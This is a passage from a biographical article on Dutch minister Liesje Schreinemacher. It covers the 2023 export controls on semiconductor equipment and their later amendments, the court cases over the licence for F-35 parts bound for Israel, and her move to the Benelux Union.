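In January 2023, two days before Rutte was due to discuss export policy with President Biden in Washington, Schreinemacher said on the television programme *Buitenhof* that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American rules and was consulting European and Asian allies. She also said the US had "justified worries" about relying on Asia for 80 per cent of advanced chips and about chips ending up in military applications. These worries closely matched the first two aims of the Dutch framework, which left room for agreement even though she insisted on a separate assessment.

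According to press reports, the US, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding at the end of that month. They did not publish its terms. Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measures in a letter of 8 March (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). The letter does not mention China or an agreement with Washington. She gave technological developments as the first reason for new controls, and added that talks with "international partners" had also shown they were necessary.

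The controls would cover the most advanced DUV immersion lithography, which prints through a layer of water, and certain deposition equipment. Schreinemacher called the choice "surgical", meaning that it should not affect the rest of the supply chain. She also restated the three aims but dropped "Western standards" from the last one. She gave no reason for the change, though the new wording fit better with controls she would soon describe as country-neutral.

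Schreinemacher would have preferred international controls, because a buyer can get around national ones if another country sells the same machine. The Netherlands would submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the EU would automatically add anything adopted there to its own list. But Wassenaar decisions need consensus, and Russia is a member. A year into the war in Ukraine, she thought agreement was unlikely and did not want to wait for it.

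The EU's dual-use regulation offered an alternative, because it lets a member state control additional goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Dutch law let the minister impose such controls by ministerial order, which is binding but does not have to pass through parliament as a bill. Other member states could then adopt the Dutch controls. Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so soon, since few of them had such equipment and nobody had used the provision allowing this before.

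### What the order covers

Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June 2023. It appeared in the government gazette on 30 June as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) and took effect on 1 September, by which time the cabinet had resigned. It bans the export of the following items without a licence from the minister:

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
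| Certain lithography machines | Printing patterns on wafers |
| EUV pellicles, and equipment for making them | Thin membranes that keep dust off the pattern in an EUV machine |
| Atomic layer deposition equipment for certain metals | Applying the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches |
| Epitaxy equipment working at 685 °C or below | Growing crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium |
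| Certain plasma deposition equipment | Filling gaps under 25 nanometres (nm) wide between metal lines with insulating material |
| Related software, technology and specially designed parts | Developing, making or using the equipment above |

For DUV machines, the order has two tests. The first is resolution, the smallest feature that a machine can print by this formula:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

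The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. ASML's immersion machines use light of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm. This is under the order's limit of 45 nm, so they meet the first test. A machine that prints through air cannot have an aperture above 1, so at this wavelength it can do no better than about 48 nm and does not meet the test.

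The second test is overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. The order applies if the maximum overlay value is 1.50 nm or less. Chipmakers can print a layer in several steps to get finer details than a single exposure allows, but only if the steps line up precisely. All of ASML's immersion machines meet the resolution test, so overlay determines which of them need a licence.

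In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published on the day of the March letter, ASML expected the controls to cover the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. It had not yet seen the exact definition, but the 1.50 nm limit matched that expectation. ASML expected no material effect on its finances. Customers making less advanced chips could manage well with older immersion machines, which still needed no Dutch licence in 2023.

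The exporter applies to the director-general of Customs for a licence and must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement on how the buyer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and withdraw it, for example if the information was false or if foreign and security policy requires it. The rule applies only to goods leaving the EU, so a sale to a German factory needs no licence.

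The government expected 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that, from a very small number of companies. It estimated the administrative costs at €188,000–334,000 initially and €20,000–54,000 a year. These estimates cover paperwork but not the sales a company would lose if the minister refused a licence, and a single lost sale could easily cost more than all the paperwork.

### China and "country-neutral" controls

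Derk Jan Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked Schreinemacher why her March letter did not mention China. She answered in *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023) that Dutch export control policy was country-neutral. Officials would judge each application on factors that included the end user and the country of destination. Eppink thought a clear line would leave fewer grey areas. Schreinemacher replied that the risk could differ between transactions with the same country.

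He also asked whether China could get the machines through an intermediary. Schreinemacher said officials would consider that risk and could refuse a licence if they had reasonable doubts. She added that a buyer could not simply move such a large and complex machine. She said Dutch staff always had to set it up, which also required export licences. The order would have no end date, although a minister could withdraw it once it was no longer needed.

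China did not treat the measures as country-neutral. In March its ambassador, Tan Jian, warned the Dutch cabinet in the *Financieele Dagblad*, and the House asked for a response. In *China* (2023), Schreinemacher wrote that the ambassador's statements were his own responsibility and that the cabinet valued respectful communication. She pointed out that trade between the two countries had been worth €73 billion in 2021, promised to keep explaining the Dutch reasoning to China, and again called the measures country-neutral. The Government of the Netherlands repeated the term on 30 June in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

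"Country-neutral" accurately describes the order, which names no country and requires a licence for exports to Taiwan or the US as much as to China. But licensing decisions can still differ greatly between countries, because the destination is one of the criteria. The American rules that started the talks were aimed at China, and at question time in November Schreinemacher herself had discussed the issue in terms of shared European concerns about China. The term therefore gives little indication of which exports she expected to stop.

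The trade lawyer Anna-Alexandra Marhold raised a different objection in February 2023, before the details were known. She thought the restrictions would probably conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and that China would certainly contest them, according to Leiden University's *Anna-Alexandra Marhold in Dutch newspaper NRC*. WTO law allows some restrictions to protect "essential security interests", but only in exceptional circumstances such as war or a crisis in international relations.

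Schreinemacher does not seem to have answered Marhold directly. She publicly defended the controls as a national security measure that she had kept as narrow as possible, which at least addresses the relevant exception. This defence is strongest for the aim of preventing military use. Preserving Dutch technological leadership is harder to defend as an essential security interest, and Marhold's objection would be considerably stronger if the government refused a licence mainly for that reason.

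### Military uses and AI

The explanatory note to the order gives military reasons for the controls. According to the note, chips made with this equipment can contribute crucially to certain advanced military applications and can be used to develop high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. The note also refers to other, unspecified long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies. It does not mention artificial intelligence. The "Al" in the annex's entry on atomic layer deposition is the chemical symbol for aluminium.

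Her December letter mentions AI once, as one possible use of the chip technology covered by the American rules. The link was much more explicit in the US. According to van der Lugt and van der Putten, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised the US government in March 2021 to coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan on refusing licences for EUV and DUV machines as a rule. Schreinemacher's order affects the supply of machines for making AI chips, but her public documents do not support the claim that she introduced it to slow down Chinese AI. Her confidential annex may contain more. Later Dutch ministers listed AI among the uses that make chips important in the Tweede Kamer's *Innovatiebeleid* (2025), though that letter was about industrial policy as a whole.

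### Amendments and the position in late 2026

Reinette Klever, her successor, extended the controls twice. The first amendment, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), appeared in the Staatscourant on 6 September 2024 and took effect the next day. It added immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, including ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Klever expected nine extra licence applications at first, then five a year.

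Her second amendment, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025. It further expanded the narrow 2023 list, adding equipment for measuring and inspecting wafers, more types of deposition and cleaning equipment, and software that optimises DUV patterns. It also covered upgrades that let a controlled lithography machine process at least 1 per cent more wafers per hour.

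The European Commission added many of the Dutch items to the EU-wide control list from 15 November 2025, and State Secretary Aukje de Vries removed them from the national order through the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), published in the Staatscourant. These items included the DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less and the deposition equipment from Schreinemacher's original list. Most of Klever's additions, including the older immersion machines, stayed under national control. Koekkoek had wanted Europe to act together from the start, but the Netherlands went first and the EU followed a little over two years later, much as Schreinemacher had suggested in her NRC interview.

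American pressure has continued. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. Otherwise, the US would have to apply its own controls to their machines, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, answered in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026) that each country ultimately decides which export controls its national security requires. Schreinemacher had taken the same position in 2022.

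Sjoerdsma has opposed the bill while continuing to cooperate with Washington. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that in June he signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that he lobbied against the bill in Washington. On 26 November he told MPs that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China altogether, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* put the country's share of revenue at 33 per cent in 2025.

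American lawmakers wanted to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to take up in December. On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would write to Congress about its concerns, as the House had already done, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

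## Caretaker minister, the F-35 parts case and later posts

The fourth Rutte cabinet resigned on 7 July 2023 because its four parties could not agree on asylum policy. It stayed on as a caretaker cabinet until 2 July 2024. Schreinemacher was a caretaker minister for about seven and a half months, excluding her maternity leave.

Caretaker ministers keep all their legal powers, but by convention they deal with current business and urgent matters and leave major new policy to the next cabinet. The House of Representatives can also declare a subject controversial, which normally puts it on hold until there is a new cabinet. Schreinemacher could still release emergency aid, decide on licences and carry out existing policy. Her order on chipmaking equipment took effect as planned on 1 September.

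On the same day, she became acting Minister of Foreign Affairs because Wopke Hoekstra had left after the cabinet nominated him for the European Commission. Hanke Bruins Slot took over on 5 September.

Schreinemacher was the first Dutch minister to take maternity leave. Geoffrey van Leeuwen held her post from 4 December 2023 to 15 April 2024 and made the minister's decisions during that time.

### The licence for F-35 parts

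Her most contested decision as a caretaker was to let companies keep sending spare parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The court case about it outlasted her term, and other ministers were responsible for most of what followed:

| Date | Event | Responsible for the licence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Decision to leave the licence unchanged | Schreinemacher |
| 15 December 2023 | District court rejects the claim against the State | Van Leeuwen |
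| 12 February 2024 | Appeal court orders a stop; the State appeals | Van Leeuwen |
| April–May 2024 | Cabinet explains how it is applying the ban | Schreinemacher |
| July 2024 | Judge finds no evasion of the ban | Reinette Klever |
| 3 October 2025 | Supreme Court orders a new assessment | Aukje de Vries |
| 14 November 2025 | Cabinet keeps Israel excluded | Aukje de Vries |

The parts come from a warehouse in Woensdrecht, one of three in the world that supply F-35 users. They belong to the United States until a customer installs them, but still need a Dutch licence to leave the country. In 2016, more than five years before Schreinemacher took office, the Dutch government issued a general licence, NL009, for them. Companies register once and can then ship parts to other F-35 countries without applying each time. They report on their shipments twice a year, so the government usually learns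 the details afterwards. The licence has no end date, and the F-35 programme is due to run until 2065.

Individual applications for arms exports go through a stricter check, which did not apply to shipments under NL009. EU governments have agreed on eight criteria, one of which requires them to refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the goods will be used in serious violations of international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. The Netherlands refused 29 applications for military exports to Israel between 2004 and 2020, according to NRC figures cited by DutchNews (2024).

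### What she decided, and on what advice

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people, and Israel responded by attacking Gaza. Israel asked for more F-35 parts, and Dutch customs asked the government whether it wanted to review the licence. *Vragen van het lid Piri (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Piri, Schreinemacher and Bruins Slot, 2023) states that Schreinemacher and Bruins Slot heard about a possible delivery on 13 October.

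Officials sent them a first memo on 19 October and a fuller one on 15 November, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *F 35 onderdelen Israel besluit over algemene vergunning NL009* (2023). In it, the ministry's legal department concluded that there was enough information about the air strikes to establish a clear risk. It also warned that this was a mandatory ground for refusal under the EU criteria. The security policy department still advised against intervening, for these main reasons:

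- Israel needed the F-35 to deter or answer attacks from Iran, Syria and Hezbollah
- stopping deliveries would damage relations with the US, Israel and other F-35 partners, and could cost Woensdrecht its position
- the licence did not allow the government to single out Israel, and amending it would take time
- Israel would probably get the parts from the warehouses in the US or Australia anyway

Officials also thought the EU criteria applied only to individual licences, which left the ministers free to weigh the risk against other interests. They told Schreinemacher she could give the risk more weight and intervene.

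She chose not to. The decision was formally hers, but it relied on Bruins Slot's foreign policy advice, and the two ministers defended it together. In *Vragen van het lid Sjoerdsma (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Sjoerdsma, Schreinemacher and Bruins Slot, 2023), the ministers wrote that they could not establish that F-35s had been involved in serious violations. They said only that the official advice had taken the risk into account, but they attached both memos, so MPs could read the legal department's conclusion.

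There were good reasons for caution about individual air strikes. Outsiders rarely know what the target was, because armies choose targets using secret intelligence, and casualty numbers alone do not show that a strike was unlawful. But these are better reasons for not declaring Israel guilty than for denying that there was a risk. The arguments about supply also partly conflict, because if Israel could easily get the parts elsewhere, stopping Dutch deliveries would have done little harm to its defence against Iran.

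The ministers said the decision was based on the second memo. If so, it came more than a month after they heard about the delivery and at least eight days after NRC reported on the warnings. The licence remained in force throughout.

Kati Piri of GroenLinks-PvdA asked whether a caretaker cabinet should have informed the House about such a sensitive delivery. The ministers replied that the House received annual reports on shipments under the licence. This answer was weak because MPs could not have learned of the choice from an annual report in time to discuss it. The published reasons for leaving the licence unchanged do not include the cabinet's caretaker status.

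MPs debated the war with three ministers on 23 November, the day after the general election. In the Tweede Kamer's *De situatie in het Midden-Oosten* (2023), Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party argued that the government should stop deliveries unless it could prove that Israel was not using the jets in Gaza. Derk Jan Eppink, by then an MP for the farmers' party BBB, thought there was too little reliable information to accuse Israel of war crimes.

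### The first judgment and the appeal

Oxfam Novib, the peace organisation PAX and The Rights Forum, which campaigns on Israel and the Palestinians, asked a court to stop the exports. They used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases. Their lawyer, Liesbeth Zegveld, argued the case on 4 December, the day Van Leeuwen took over, according to The Rights Forum's *Judge rejects demand for ban on supply of F-35 parts to Israel* (2023).

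The District Court of The Hague (2023) rejected the claim on 15 December. The judge thought it very likely that the F-35 contributed to Israel's ability to carry out bombing raids, including any unlawful ones. But the judge found that the government did not have to reapply the EU criteria to a licence it had already issued. The minister had wide freedom in foreign and security policy and could reasonably have decided as she did.

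The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned this judgment on 12 February. It held that the legal test was whether there was a clear risk that Israel would use F-35s in violations, not whether it had demonstrably done so already, as Schreinemacher had asked. The court counted past conduct as evidence of that risk even if no court had ruled on it, because otherwise the test would have little meaning.

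The judges found many indications of violations. At least 19,000 people had died in Gaza, 60 per cent of homes were damaged or destroyed, and almost half of the bombs were unguided. The State itself confirmed that F-35s were supporting Israeli ground troops, and an F-35 pilot had described bombing targets in Gaza. The judges concluded that the jets had taken part in bombing, but thought supporting the troops would have been enough on its own, because the Arms Trade Treaty also covers weapons that could "facilitate" a serious violation.

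The court then ruled that the test applied to this existing licence, because the licence had no end date and the last assessment was more than seven years old. Otherwise, a government could avoid the EU criteria by issuing permanent licences. Schreinemacher had also chosen to reassess the licence, which meant she had to apply the mandatory criteria. If there was a clear risk, good relations with Israel and the US could not outweigh it.

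The State argued that courts should leave such decisions to the government, and that it had promised the US unrestricted deliveries. The court gave more weight to the rules on the arms trade and the Geneva Conventions. It was not persuaded that Israel could get the parts elsewhere, since other countries might also be acting unlawfully by supplying them. To allow for Israel's need to defend itself, the court said the government could issue a new licence if a regional war broke out, on condition that Israel did not use the parts in Gaza.

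The State had seven days to stop the exports. Van Leeuwen complied but appealed to the Supreme Court the same day, as announced in the Government of the Netherlands' *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024). He objected mainly because he believed foreign policy was for the State, not the court, to decide, and he said the Netherlands had to remain a reliable partner for other F-35 countries. That same month, the government amended the licence to exclude Israel, although in November officials had ruled out amending it at short notice.

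### After her return

Schreinemacher returned on 15 April 2024 and left the ban in place. In a letter of 24 April (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the cabinet explained that it could not simply resume deliveries to help Israel defend itself against attacks from the region. It noted that the appeal court had left room for a new licence, with conditions, if a regional war broke out.

Critics suspected that the government was looking for a way around the ban. Schreinemacher denied this on 16 May in her answers to *Vragen van de leden Dassen (Volt), Piri (GroenLinks-PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2024). She wrote that nobody had been asked to find other routes, and that there were no agreements on supplying Israel through other countries. Exports to other F-35 users continued. For parts going to the US, officials assessed only the US as the destination, because years could pass before anyone knew which country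 would receive the finished aircraft. This approach is reasonable for new aircraft, but it cannot guarantee that no part reaches Israel. When MPs asked if she could rule that out, she referred them to the April letter.

Her term ended on 2 July 2024, when Klever succeeded her. The three organisations had gone back to court in June over shipments through the US. In July the judge ruled that the organisations were reading the ban too broadly, according to DutchNews' *Court finds no evidence government is dodging F-35 export ban* (2024). In April 2025 the government excluded Israel from two other general licences so it could check exports of strategic goods in advance, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025).

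### The Supreme Court and the 2025 reassessment

On 3 October 2025 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) set aside the appeal judgment, against the recommendation of its advocate general. It held that the minister had not been obliged to reassess the licence, but had to apply the clear-risk test once she did. It also held that the appeal court should have sent the decision back to the minister instead of assessing the risk itself. The Supreme Court gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence and excluded Israel from it in the meantime.

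The Supreme Court ruled that the decision was the government's to make, but that the government had made it in the wrong way. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet welcomed the judgment as confirmation that foreign policy is a matter for the government. It also accepted that wider foreign policy interests could play no part in the test. By that standard, most of Schreinemacher's reasons in 2023 should not have counted. The Supreme Court did not decide whether there had been a clear risk, but her legal department had told her that there was.

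Some legal scholars thought the judgment conceded too much to the State. In Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025), they criticised the Supreme Court for focusing much more on the wording of the international rules than on their purpose.

The cabinet completed its reassessment on 14 November 2025 and kept Israel excluded. According to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, it thought a month was too short to judge whether the ceasefire Israel and Hamas had agreed on 10 October would last. It promised another review within six months. In answers to MPs republished on berthub.eu, the cabinet disagreed that countries receiving parts from the Netherlands should stop passing them on to Israel.

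The next review was due by mid-May 2026. By then the trade minister was Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who as an MP had questioned Schreinemacher about the original decision. It is unconfirmed whether Israel was still excluded in late 2026.

### The childcare benefits committee

In 2025 Schreinemacher sat on a Ministry of Finance advisory committee on objections about childcare benefits. The tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay large sums, a scandal that brought down the previous Rutte cabinet in 2021. The committee hears objections from parents who disagree with a decision on their compensation and advises the government, which makes the decision and must give reasons if it departs from the advice. Her official CV lists no other post between her time as minister and her move to the Benelux Union.

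### Deputy Secretary-General of the Benelux Union

EU law explicitly allows the three Benelux countries to cooperate more closely than the EU as a whole, and they sometimes try arrangements that others adopt later. For example, they abolished checks on people at their shared borders 25 years before the Schengen agreement.

The Benelux Committee of Ministers, made up of the three foreign ministers, appointed Schreinemacher at the end of 2025. According to the Benelux Union (2026), she took office with Secretary-General Ariadne Petridis, formerly Belgium's ambassador to NATO, and Deputy Secretary-General Tom Köller, formerly director of defence policy in Luxembourg. The three form a college whose three-year term runs to the end of 2028, and they lead a staff of about 50 in Brussels.

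She has less direct influence in this post than she had as a minister, because the secretariat prepares and supports cooperation while the three governments decide what to agree to. The Benelux Union describes its day-to-day management as a team effort and names no policy area for which she alone is responsible.

The Netherlands holds the annual presidency in 2026. The Benelux Union's *Jaarplan 2026* (2026) has three priorities for the year:

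- **Economy and internal market:** removing barriers to cross-border business, including supply restrictions that stop retailers from buying goods in another country
- **Security and resilience:** preparing for crises, sharing knowledge about hybrid threats and making more use of the Benelux police treaty
- **Energy and the green transition:** improving energy security, cooperating on offshore wind and working towards a circular economy by 2050

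Two of the more concrete plans are agreements that would let police investigate across borders and consult each other's population registers directly. The Benelux countries also expected Poland to join their treaty with the Baltic states on recognising higher education qualifications.

Schreinemacher has mostly spoken about the Union in general terms. When she was appointed, she called it "a driving force for innovation and collaboration" and mentioned police cooperation, the internal market and resilience. In the foreword to the annual plan, she and her two colleagues promised particular attention to removing obstacles for small and medium-sized businesses, a subject she had worked on as an MEP. The European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, listed her as a speaker in 2026.
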